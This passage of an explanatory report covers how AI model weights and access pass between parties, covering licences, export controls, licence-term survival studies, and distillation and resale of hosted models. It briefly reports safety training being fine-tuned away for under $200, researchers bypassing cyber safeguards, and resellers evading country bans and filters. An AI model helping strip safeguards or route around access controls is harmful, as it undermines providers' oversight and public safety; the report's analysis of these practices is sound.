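# Controls on the onward transfer and re-use of licensed AI models

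## What onward transfer of an AI model is

Onward transfer occurs when the party that a developer first allowed to use an AI model passes the model, or access to it, to a third party. Models are expensive to train but cost almost nothing to copy, so developers usually want a say in who gets them next. Re-use means using the model, its outputs or a version built from it for a purpose or in a product that the original permission did not cover. A company that gives a supplier an unaltered copy for the task the developer agreed to has transferred the model without re-using it. A company that keeps its copy but turns a customer-service assistant into a trading tool has re-used the model without transferring it. Developers limit both mainly by contract, and governments limit transfers through export law.

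In a hypothetical case, a developer in the United States licenses a model to a bank in London. The bank gives it to a contractor, also in London, who fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples, here the bank's old loan reports. The bank's affiliate in Singapore, a separate company under the same owner, then uses the fine-tuned model to write its own loan reports. Every step is ordinary business, and none involves theft. Real banks already take the first step. HSBC, which has offices in 57 countries and territories, announced in December 2025 that it would run the commercial models of the French developer Mistral AI on its own systems, partly to improve a tool that its staff use around the world.

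### Weights

Each transfer along the chain passes on a file of numbers, the model's weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the weights contain most of what that money buys. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without telling the developer. Someone who gives the file away still has a copy, which is not true of a missile or a chip.

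Hardware sets some limit on who can run a model. Solaiman (2023) pointed out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a person may be free to download a large model but have no machine able to run it. That is still true of the largest models, but while it stops hobbyists, it would hardly stop a bank, and anyone with the money can rent the machines.

### Three ways of getting a model

With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers. The bank's staff type questions into an app, or the bank's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model's answers are sent back. The bank holds only its account and any answers it has saved. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that after release a host can still monitor use, cap the number of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer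 or retire the model. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), an early case for this arrangement, notes that a quota on requests can also hinder users who want to train a new model on the old one's answers, a practice now called distillation.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain an export licence before making its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models available to any foreign person. Anthropic replied that it could not screen out foreigners at short notice and disabled both models for everyone. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the department withdrew the control on June 30. Customers who had broken no rule lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks because none of them had a copy.

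The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, usually under a licence, and each recipient then holds a complete working copy. The developer can take down its own page, and hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can remove the copies they carry, which deters casual users. But nobody can remove the copies people have already downloaded, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. By mid-2026 people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and Qwen was the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

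Some developers check who is asking before they allow a download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends such checks for the riskiest scientifically useful models, so that only credentialed researchers can download them. These checks limit who gets the first copy but don't control what happens to that copy afterwards.

Private supply falls between hosting and open release. The developer delivers the weights to one customer, for use on that customer's machines, and keeps them secret from everyone else. The invented bank has chosen this form, and Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) give an example of the conditions involved. A customer who receives weights must guard them as it guards its own secrets and report any leak at once. When the contract ends, it has seven days to destroy every copy, including customised versions, and certify that it has done so. Mistral marks each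 customer's copy so that it can trace a leaked one, but the mark does not give the company access to the copy. Mistral AI (2026) also reserves the right to one audit a year, on ten business days' notice, of customers who run models on their own machines.

All of these are promises. Mistral keeps a right to suspend a customer's access but says it has no access to the customer's machines, so suspension there seems to depend on the customer's good faith. The bank physically holds the same thing as a downloader, but the developer knows the bank's name and has its signature.

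Possessing a model's weights usually brings the power to copy them and to switch the model off, but engineering can separate these powers. Google sells a version of its cloud that runs on a customer's premises with no outside connection and offers the closed Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud* page says that Google cannot remotely access it or shut it down. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a related product that puts Gemini in a sealed machine with eight Nvidia processors. The head of the company selling it told VentureBeat that the weights vanish when the power goes off and that the machine disables itself if anyone tampers with it. By the seller's account, the customer has the weights in the building but cannot copy them, and Google cannot turn them off remotely.

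### Two kinds of licence

"Licence" can refer to two separate permissions, and having one does not provide the other. Here it means a developer's permission to use a model on stated terms. If the user breaks those terms, the developer can complain or sue. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad or to a foreign person. Doing so without one can be an offence, even if the developer approves.

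Even a licence that looks generous can exclude some users. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) lets anyone copy, modify, distribute and sublicense certain weights free of charge, but withholds all these rights from any company whose worldwide revenue exceeds $20 million a month. The London bank could download the weights but would have no right to use them, while its contractor, if small enough, could lawfully use the same file. Some models come with no stated terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found an explicit licence for 425 and an acceptable-use policy for 106.

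In export law, a transfer covers more than shipping something across a border. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a legal commentary, the June 2026 order to Anthropic covered exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country. It also covered access by Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order treated access to a hosted model as an export too, which the commentary describes as novel.

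China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on a list of AI technologies in October 2026, but they would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains that, under the interim rules, a Chinese company must register with the government before it licenses a listed technology abroad. The government's controls therefore apply to the developer's own act of granting a licence.

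### The chain, step by step

The table shows the invented model's path from the developer to Singapore. The last column applies if the US government has made the model subject to controls, which it has done for very few models.

| Step | Transfer or re-use? | What the developer's contract could govern | What an export licence could govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer supplies weights to the bank | First transfer | Purpose, secrecy, audits, return or destruction | Export to the United Kingdom |
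| Bank gives a copy to the contractor | Onward transfer | Whether the bank may share, and on what terms | Transfer within the United Kingdom |
| Contractor fine-tunes the copy | Re-use, if the licence did not allow it | Right to modify, ownership of the new version | Usually no new event, but the new version may stay controlled |
| Affiliate in Singapore uses the result | Onward transfer, and re-use if the purpose is new | Whether affiliates count as permitted users | Re-export to Singapore |

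The developer first loses some control when the bank hands the model to the contractor. Mistral's terms would allow this as far as the work requires, if the contractor has agreed in writing to confidentiality duties at least as strict as the bank's. But the developer has no contract with the contractor, and a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it (the rule of privity). Developers try to solve this with flow-down clauses, which require each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next. A government can restrict transfers whether or not anyone has signed a contract. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) noted that a January 2025 US rule on the weights of the most advanced closed models would have applied even inside China. A Chinese company that had trained its own model on American-controlled chips would have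 needed a US export licence to pass it to another Chinese company there. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Fine-tuning produces a derivative model, which complicates ownership. Under Mistral's terms, the bank would own what it had developed to customise the model but would have to destroy the combined product when the contract ended. The January 2025 rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that later training, including fine-tuning, counted towards that total. Fine-tuning alone therefore could not have brought a covered model back under the threshold.

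The affiliate might receive its own copy of the model in Singapore, which is clearly a transfer. It might instead send questions to a copy running in London, so that no weights leave Britain. Whether this counts as a transfer depends on which country's law applies. The American order of June 2026 would have covered it, because the order applied to access by any foreign person, but the Chinese proposal does not cover access through an API.

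If the bank had used hosted access instead, it could have given the contractor only a login, not a model file. The contractor could have fine-tuned the model only through the provider's own service, where the provider could see the work. If the model had been free to download, the contractor and the affiliate could each have downloaded the original, and the developer would probably never have heard of them or the bank. The January 2025 rule exempted published weights altogether.

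### Reasons for control, and against it

Misuse is the reason developers and safety researchers give most often for controlling onward transfer. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. One person who does this can pass the altered model to thousands of people who could not have made it. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open weights, accept this point. They add that altering and running the largest models still takes serious hardware and skill, so the danger at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

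Governments worry that models will reach rival states. The June 2026 order cited the risk that Anthropic's models would reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It came after a report that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic answered that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. If that is right, the order did little to keep such capabilities from anyone.

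Developers also restrict onward transfer for commercial reasons. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model does not want a customer to become a rival distributor, and Mistral's terms forbid customers from marketing its models as a standalone product without consent. The same clause also slows the spread of a dangerous model, so it is hard to tell from a contract alone whether its drafter was thinking of safety or sales.

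The first argument against control is that it can hinder research. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims far better when they have access to the model. Competition also suffers if a few companies decide who may build on which models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, weighed these benefits in a July 2024 report on open weights and recommended watching for risks but not restricting the models then available (NTIA, 2024).

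Controls matter more for poorer countries, because few of them could pay to train a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that without open weights, communities in low-resource regions risk exclusion from the benefits of AI. Open weights let local developers adapt a model to a language that no large company serves. Controls also make users dependent on the supplier. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned at the G7 summit in June 2026 that if America could cut off access overnight, it would hurt both the economies building on American AI and the American companies. Chinese controls could do similar damage. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that the start-ups and research institutions around the world that rely on Chinese open models may have even more to lose from such controls than China's own industry.

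Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the safety report's term for the risk that a given release or transfer adds to what already exists. If equally capable weights are already free to download, stopping the bank's contractor from sharing its copy mostly protects the developer's revenue. The weakness of judging models by marginal risk is that each new model can pass by adding only a little risk over the last, and these small increases can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept.

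## Licence clauses that follow downloadable weights

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer controls their use mainly through the licence posted beside the file. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 this way in July 2026, as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026) with a licence that fits on a page. Other licences are much longer but use the same few types of clause. These cover what the user may and may not do, which later models count as derivatives, and what the next recipient must receive with the file. Many licences also set different terms for large and small companies.

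### The grant

Moonshot AI gives anyone who obtains Kimi K3 permission to "deal in the Software without restriction", including by copying, fine-tuning, sublicensing and selling it. The wording comes from the MIT licence, a short software licence that requires little more than keeping its notice on copies. Moonshot makes the permission subject to additional conditions, so someone who ignores one has no permission. This matters only if the developer has a legal right in the weights, and lawyers disagree about whether it does.

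The licence for Mistral Large 4, whose weights came out on October 29, 2026, has a similar base. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes it as a modified MIT licence that allows further training and commercial use. Amazon wrote a new licence for Ergo, released on December 1. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, users may run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute Ergo, including commercially, as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy.

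A licence can also grant only narrow rights from the start. Mistral put some models under a "non-production" licence, and IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, notes that nobody, not even the smallest business, may supply those models commercially without a separate agreement.

### Banned uses

The Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) combines an open-source style of grant with a list of prohibited uses, such as surveillance or producing misinformation. BigScience, a research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under a RAIL. Meta includes an acceptable-use policy in its licence for the Llama models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has no list of prohibited uses. Moonshot asks only that users "comply with applicable laws and regulations", so surveillance that is legal where the user lives does not breach the licence.

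The Free Software Foundation, a US group that campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, rejected the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025. In a statement reprinted in Tux Machines' *Llama 3.1 Community License is not a free software license* (2025), the foundation objected that such a licence gives the licensor powers that belong to elected legislatures. The objection is strongest where the licence bans a use that is lawful but contested, because one company then decides the question for users in every country. It is weaker for bans on crimes, which add little to the law except that they let the developer, as well as the police, act against violators.

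Most popular models have no such ban. Chae and colleagues found use policies for 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, and these come from a few developers. In 89 cases the policy is part of a custom licence, such as Llama's or a RAIL. The other 17 are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. Chae and colleagues left out the sample's 96 Qwen models. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the licences nor the model cards (the description pages on Hugging Face) mention it. Counting those models would nearly double the total, though a policy that downloaders never see probably should not count.

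### Why a use ban clashes with Apache 2.0

Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a software licence that also covers 223 of the 500 models in the sample. Section 2 of the licence gives every recipient broad rights to copy, modify and distribute the work, with no condition about purpose. Section 4 lists the conditions for passing the work on, mainly to include the licence and keep the existing notices. Chae and colleagues read that list as exhaustive. On that reading, a ban on particular uses would be an extra condition that the licence does not allow.

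If a company uses an Apache-licensed Qwen model for something Alibaba's policy forbids, it keeps its licence, because the licence never depended on the policy. Alibaba could argue that the company separately agreed to the policy, but a company that downloaded the model from Hugging Face may not know the policy exists.

The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, deliberately rejects any that discriminate against a field of endeavour, so a developer has to choose between banning particular uses and having the open-source label. Under Apache 2.0, a person who fine-tunes a model may put stricter terms on the result, but anyone who dislikes those terms can go back to the original. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require derivatives to carry the same licence and forbid added restrictions, so a developer who merges GPL material with a RAIL model cannot obey both licences.

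Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models, attaching the use policy as an exhibit and adding explicit rules on training with their outputs. This would fix the drafting problem but remove what makes Apache attractive. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, said in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that Apache 2.0 suits weights partly because it is so widely understood. He also warned that restrictive, unfamiliar licences carry a legal risk that real open-source licences do not.

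### What counts as a derivative

Most of the other clauses depend on what counts as a "derivative". Fine-tuned and compressed copies plainly count, but the status of a model trained from scratch on another model's answers is much less clear. Moonshot applies its conditions to "derivative works" without defining them. When it used similar wording for the earlier Kimi K2, Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked an open-source mailing list whether the licence would apply to his own model if he used Kimi only to clean the training dataset, which the licence text does not specify.

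BigScience's OpenRAIL-M licence, a later member of the RAIL family, defines derivatives broadly. The definition includes a new model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly, so the use bans still apply after distillation, at least on paper.

A derivative can also inherit terms from more than one parent. Chae and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built its distilled models by further training other companies' open models. DeepSeek released the results under the MIT licence, but the terms of the original base models still apply, so the MIT label alone does not tell users all the terms that bind them.

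### Passing the terms on

Developers have several ways to apply licence terms to later recipients of a model. OpenRAIL-M uses a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the use restrictions in their agreement with the recipient.

Moonshot relies on a notice to pass on the licence conditions for Kimi K3. All copies of the model, or substantial portions of it, must include the copyright line and the licence text. Nobody has to sign anything or get the next recipient's agreement. Recipients will find the conditions only if they open the file.

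Under Mistral AI's research licence, when someone passes on an unmodified Mistral model, Mistral itself licenses the model directly to the recipient on the same terms. This is meant to create an agreement between Mistral and the recipient even if they have never been in contact, though it is uncertain whether a court would hold the recipient to it. People who make their own derivatives may distribute them under "additional or different terms", but Mistral's terms continue to govern the part that Mistral made. Every copy of the model must also include a text file with the words "Licensed by Mistral AI under the Mistral AI Research License".

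### Credit and size thresholds

Under Moonshot's display clause, if a product that uses Kimi K3 has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month, its maker must show the name "Kimi K3" prominently on the user interface rather than only in a text file.

Such a clause can be awkward to apply, as the invented London bank shows. The bank's lending business earns well over $20 million a month. If Kimi K3 only drafts reports for the bank's own staff, an exemption for internal use applies. If the bank sends those reports to borrowers, the exemption ends because outsiders are receiving the model's outputs. The name must then appear on the user interface of the "product or service", but it is unclear what counts as the user interface of a loan. Duan raised related doubts about the Kimi K2 clause. He could not tell how much a product must rely on the model before the model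 "is used for" it, or how to count monthly users when each recipient may sublicense to others.

Other clauses based on a company's size require payment or withdraw permission. TechTarget reports that Meta restricts commercial use of Llama above a certain number of users. In a Hacker News discussion under a comment by satvikpendem, another user quoted the threshold as 700 million users a month, which only a handful of companies in the world could reach. Mistral's 2025 licence sets a revenue limit that affects far more companies. VentureBeat's article on Devstral 2, a coding model under that licence, notes that the limit applies to internal use and to fine-tuned versions, so a large company cannot avoid it by using a start-up's derivative.

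| Licence | Who is caught | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Get separate permission from Meta |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K2" |
| Mistral's modified MIT, 2025 | Companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue | Buy a commercial licence before any use |
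| Kimi K3, July 2026 (keeps the display duty) | Groups that sell access to models and take more than $20 million in any 12 months | Sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Anyone who offers the model as a service | Get a commercial licence |
| Ergo, December 2026 | Groups that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year | Make a separate deal with Amazon |

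The 2026 licences are aimed at companies that rent out models. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, called Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is over it. The clause covers any commercial purpose and applies to any group that has a model-hosting business of any size, if the group's total revenue is over the limit. Read literally, it would require a cloud company to get Moonshot's agreement before putting Kimi K3 in a shopping assistant, even if the company hosted only other developers' models. A host's customers have to be careful too. IntuitionLabs warns that a cloud provider's standard contract does not satisfy a model maker's own threshold or attribution clause. Moonshot exempts people who use Kimi K3 through its own products or its certified partners, but not customers of an uncertified host.

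Amazon's clause, as reported in International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026), is similar to Moonshot's. Both companies sell access to their own models, and both clauses stop large rivals from selling access to those models without paying. The clauses would make little sense as a safety measure, since a company with $19 million in revenue may host Kimi K3 for anyone it likes.

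### Regions, outputs and the end of permission

TechTarget lists geographic restrictions among Llama's terms. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can read images, for example, grants no rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there. As with Mistral's revenue limit, the excluded companies can still download the file but have no right to use it.

The same article says that Meta prohibits using Llama to train competing models. That fits Meta's early licences, but from Llama 3.1 onwards Meta has allowed people to train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. This requirement is less restrictive than a ban, and it lets Meta see who has built on its work, if people comply. Moonshot does not restrict such training, except where the new model might count as a derivative work.

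Moonshot's licence also has no termination clause, so a licensee who breaches it gets no warning letter and no time to fix the breach. Permission depends on meeting the conditions. Under Mistral's 2025 licence, a growing company loses its rights in the month its revenue passes the limit, probably without Mistral knowing. Because the weights are released openly, Mistral has no list of recipients to contact.

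### A restricted model on its way into an app

Suppose a developer releases a model under a licence that bans surveillance and has a flow-down clause. A small company fine-tunes the model to summarise calls to a help line and posts the new version. A volunteer compresses it to run on a laptop, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and posts the result. An app maker puts the compressed file into a note-taking app. An employer buys the app and uses it to watch its staff.

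The fine-tuning company must include the original licence and impose the surveillance ban on whoever downloads its version. It may add terms for its own work, but it cannot drop the developer's. The volunteer's compressed file derives from both earlier versions, so both sets of terms must go with it, even though the volunteer did no new training. The app maker can put its own code under almost any licence, but the model inside remains under the original terms. The app maker must include those terms and write the ban into the agreement that its customers accept.

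If everyone passes on the licence terms, the employer's surveillance breaches terms it agreed to. But anyone along the way can drop them. The volunteer might choose "MIT" on the upload form because that is what volunteers usually choose. Hugging Face has a field for naming the base model, which would let the next person look up its licence, but only 29.6% of models have it filled in. The app maker is the most likely to drop the terms, because software developers tend to treat the licence file in a project as a statement about their own code. The employer then sees an ordinary software agreement that doesn't mention surveillance.

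If the base model were Kimi K3, fewer licence terms could be lost as the model was passed on. Each copy should still include the licence text, and the app would have to display the Kimi K3 name if it grew large enough. But the employer would have broken the licence only if monitoring staff in this way was illegal.

### How often the terms survive

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada measured how often licence terms carry over when models from Hugging Face are used in software on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They started with the 9,112 Hugging Face models that had more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python programs that named one of them. They then parsed each program to confirm that it loaded the model, which left 136,375 repositories (project code folders) using 6,999 models. They identified the licences in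 each repository with a scanner called ScanCode.

Only 0.4% of the repositories kept the terms of a licence written for machine learning when their model had one, and 6.7% kept non-commercial terms. Non-commercial terms survived more often at the earlier step from training dataset to model, where 20.7% were kept. At both steps the usual replacement was a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which requires little beyond keeping its notices. The researchers classed 128,568 of the 362,424 links from model to repository (35.5%) as violations.

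*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the group's next study of lost terms, traced 232,270 complete chains from dataset to model to application, of which 87,639 had a recognisable licence at all three points. In those chains, machine-learning licences such as OpenRAIL and Llama's carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a machine-learning licence that bans certain uses. Of the 321 applications in the sample that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence.

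The 0.4% and 4.2% figures come from different samples, so the rise is not evidence of progress, and neither study explains the gap. The 2026 chains include only models that declare their training data. About 7% of models on Hugging Face do, and their developers may be more careful in other ways. A model with twenty declared datasets also produces twenty chains for each application, so a few well-documented models can have a large effect on the result. Differences in scoring may also contribute to the gap. The 2025 study lists 513,561 licence labels for its 136,375 repositories, nearly four each. If it scored every label separately, a repository that kept the model's licence beside three others would count mostly as a loss. The 2026 study checked only whether the model's type of licence appeared anywhere in the application's set. Under both methods, more than 95% of applications dropped the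 model's licence.

A missing label does not prove a breach, however. Jewitt and colleagues note that an application's code may carry a different licence as long as the project includes the model's original terms. Those terms could be in a file that the scanner misidentifies, or in an agreement outside the repository. Many of these repositories probably also contain no weights. The researchers found them by searching for code that loads a model by name, and such code typically downloads the model from Hugging Face when the program runs. A duty on people who distribute copies may not apply to someone who distributes only the model's name. The user then receives the model from the source that displays its licence, but through a program that does not show that page.

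The estimate of violations is just as sensitive to the rules applied. When the 2025 study applied the European Commission's compatibility rules to the same links, the violation rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%, and with rules from an earlier academic study it was 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the older rules not covering machine-learning licences. But in 84.9% of the violations they found, a machine-learning licence was replaced by a permissive one, and an app's own label is least reliable as evidence of a violation in those cases.

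The figures show that the next developer will usually find no sign of the restriction. None of these studies tried to measure how many people used a model for something its licence bans. The figures also cover public code on GitHub, not the commercial products that companies keep private, and they may miss the newest terms. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* lists the Kimi K2 licence as "Permissive" even though it includes a display duty, so a tool that relied on that category would not flag a product with 100 million users that left out the name.

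In the 2026 study, 39.0% of copyleft licences survived the step from model to application, compared with 4.2% of machine-learning licences. Some of this may be coincidence, because many developers choose the GPL for their own reasons. But in the 2025 data, copyleft made up 6.3% of the licence labels in repositories and survived 25.3% of the time, which is too often for chance alone. Software developers have had decades to get used to copyleft, and companies run tools that warn them when a component is under a copyleft licence, while no comparable tool tracks a use ban from Hugging Face to GitHub.

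Developers often fail to comply with permissive licences too, although these require very little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application were all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, and checked whether each came with the full licence text and a notice naming a copyright holder. Only 3.2% of the 4,077 models and 2.3% of the 1,015 datasets had both. Among 462 models and datasets from fifteen prominent organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, seven (1.5%) had both.

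The group uses "permissive-washing" to describe giving a model a permissive licence label without the paperwork that is supposed to grant the permissions. Without that paperwork, developers can't meet any duty to pass the terms on. For example, the text-matching model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache 2.0 label but no full licence text, so the 907 applications in the study that use it have no such text to preserve. Even when a model's paperwork was complete, applications rarely preserved it. Of 2,104 links from fully documented models to applications, 121 preserved the model's copyright notice. The test required a literal match, ignoring only punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed credit given in other words.

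The applications included both the licence text and their own copyright notice in 74.2% of cases. Many of the same people presumably use both sites, so carelessness alone does not explain the difference. GitHub projects customarily keep the licence in a separate file, so anyone who copies the project also copies the licence. On Hugging Face, the uploader usually fills in a field on the model card, and 97.0% of the licence information that the researchers found there was in the card's text, which people do not get if they copy only the weights.

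## Resale and distillation of hosted models

Customers of a hosted model do not receive a copy of it, so they cannot pass on copies without the licence terms. They can still let other people use their accounts, which is resale if they charge for it. They can also save the model's answers and train other models on them, which is distillation. Providers restrict both practices in their terms of service, and since February 2026 American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of organising both on a very large scale.

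### What customers agree to

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business may build Claude into products for its own customers but may not resell the service without Anthropic's express approval. The terms clearly allow a help-desk program that drafts replies with Claude and require approval for a website that sells only access to Claude. An app that lets subscribers choose among several companies' chatbots is harder to classify, and its maker would be wise to get written approval.

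The same clause forbids customers from using Claude to build "a competing product or service", which includes training a competing AI model, or from helping anyone else do so. A company that used Claude to write a rival coding tool could therefore breach Anthropic's terms even if it trained no model. OpenAI's and Google's corresponding bans cover only competing models.

Customers own the answers they receive from Claude, as long as they comply with Anthropic's terms. But owning an answer does not give them the right to train a rival model on it. Anthropic, in turn, may not train models on what business customers send or receive.

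Anthropic addresses account sharing by holding the customer responsible for all activity under its account, no matter who uses it. The customer must also answer reasonable requests to verify its identity and its use of the service. It cannot transfer the contract to another company without written consent.

Customers may use Claude only in countries that Anthropic supports, which do not include China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic also refuses commercial access to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, citing national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Since September 2025 it has excluded any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. If a Chinese group bought most of the invented London bank, the bank would lose access to Claude even though its staff and computers had not moved.

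Anthropic can suspend a customer without going to court as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken these rules. A contract claim would often recover little, because the terms exclude lost profits and cap most damages at the fees paid in the previous twelve months. Suspension is a much stronger remedy than any Mistral has against a customer who holds its weights, but Anthropic needs to know who is behind an account to use it against the right people.

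### How distillation works

Distillation uses a teacher model, which already does some task well, to train a student model, which has usually learned to write from ordinary text but does the task badly. The student's developer first collects questions that require the desired skill, then sends them to the teacher and keeps the good answers. In programming and mathematics, the developer can automate much of this filtering by running the code or checking the result.

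The developer then trains the student to reproduce the answers that are left. The student reads a question x and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability p. If the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the student's error is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

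If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds about 1.6 to the error, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.8, it would add about 0.2. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error over many thousands of answers, until the student tends to answer new questions as the teacher would.

A developer that runs the teacher can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for all tokens at each position, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described this method in 2015. Customers of a hosted model usually see only the text. They can also have the teacher grade several answers written by the student, then train the student further to favour the kind that scored well. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers in this way.

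Distillation does not require the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, which may differ in number and arrangement, and many different settings of the weights can produce similar answers. The file containing the teacher's weights can stay secure in a data centre while the service continually sends text to users, as it is designed to do.

Recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are more useful for distillation than other text because they show a student model how to reach a result as well as what the result is. Providers therefore hide or summarise most of this reasoning. OpenAI calls it "protected reasoning" in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* and says that extracting it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

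A student model does not automatically acquire its teacher's safeguards. It learns refusals only if its developer includes them in the training examples, and the filters that a provider runs alongside its model stay on the provider's machines. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of a student that learns from harmless coding answers and can then use the skill for cyberattacks. The student's developer could add new safeguards, but Anthropic complains in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities.

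Leading laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes distillation as a method that every AI laboratory uses. The London bank might want to use it too. It could have a large hosted model sort 10,000 old loan reports by risk, then train a small model on the results and run that on its own computers. The bank would still need to check the provider's terms, even though a small sorting model would hardly compete with Claude or ChatGPT.

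### Resellers

An unauthorised reseller takes requests from people the provider would turn away, submits them through accounts it controls, and passes back the answers. The provider sees the account and the text of each request, but not who wrote it or what happens to the answer. Lending a login to a contractor has the same effect on a small scale, except that the provider knows the customer who lent it.

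Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one resale network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Banning the accounts one by one achieves little because, according to Just Security, others replaced them within hours.

Resale also matters when no one is using the access to train a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic's filters blocked one request about research that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. The company banned the accounts in May, but the operator had access again within days.

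Some resellers also record their customers' exchanges with the models. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on exchanges with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. An intermediary that provided access to Claude had recorded its users' exchanges and sold the transcripts. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory, had set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, and Anthropic inferred that its purpose was to gather training data. That may be right, but selling American models to people who cannot otherwise get them could also be profitable in itself.

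Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly sending their own customers' requests to Claude. It said that in one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and saved at least some of the results for training. The customers thought they were using Kimi. One of them, an engineer working on a system for a large Chinese state-owned company, had no way of knowing that the requests exposed internal code and live passwords to an American provider.

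Such intermediaries serve large companies and universities as well as small start-ups. A draft report by the House of Representatives' China committee identified three operators that offered American models to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, and Tsinghua and Peking universities, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

### Anthropic's counts

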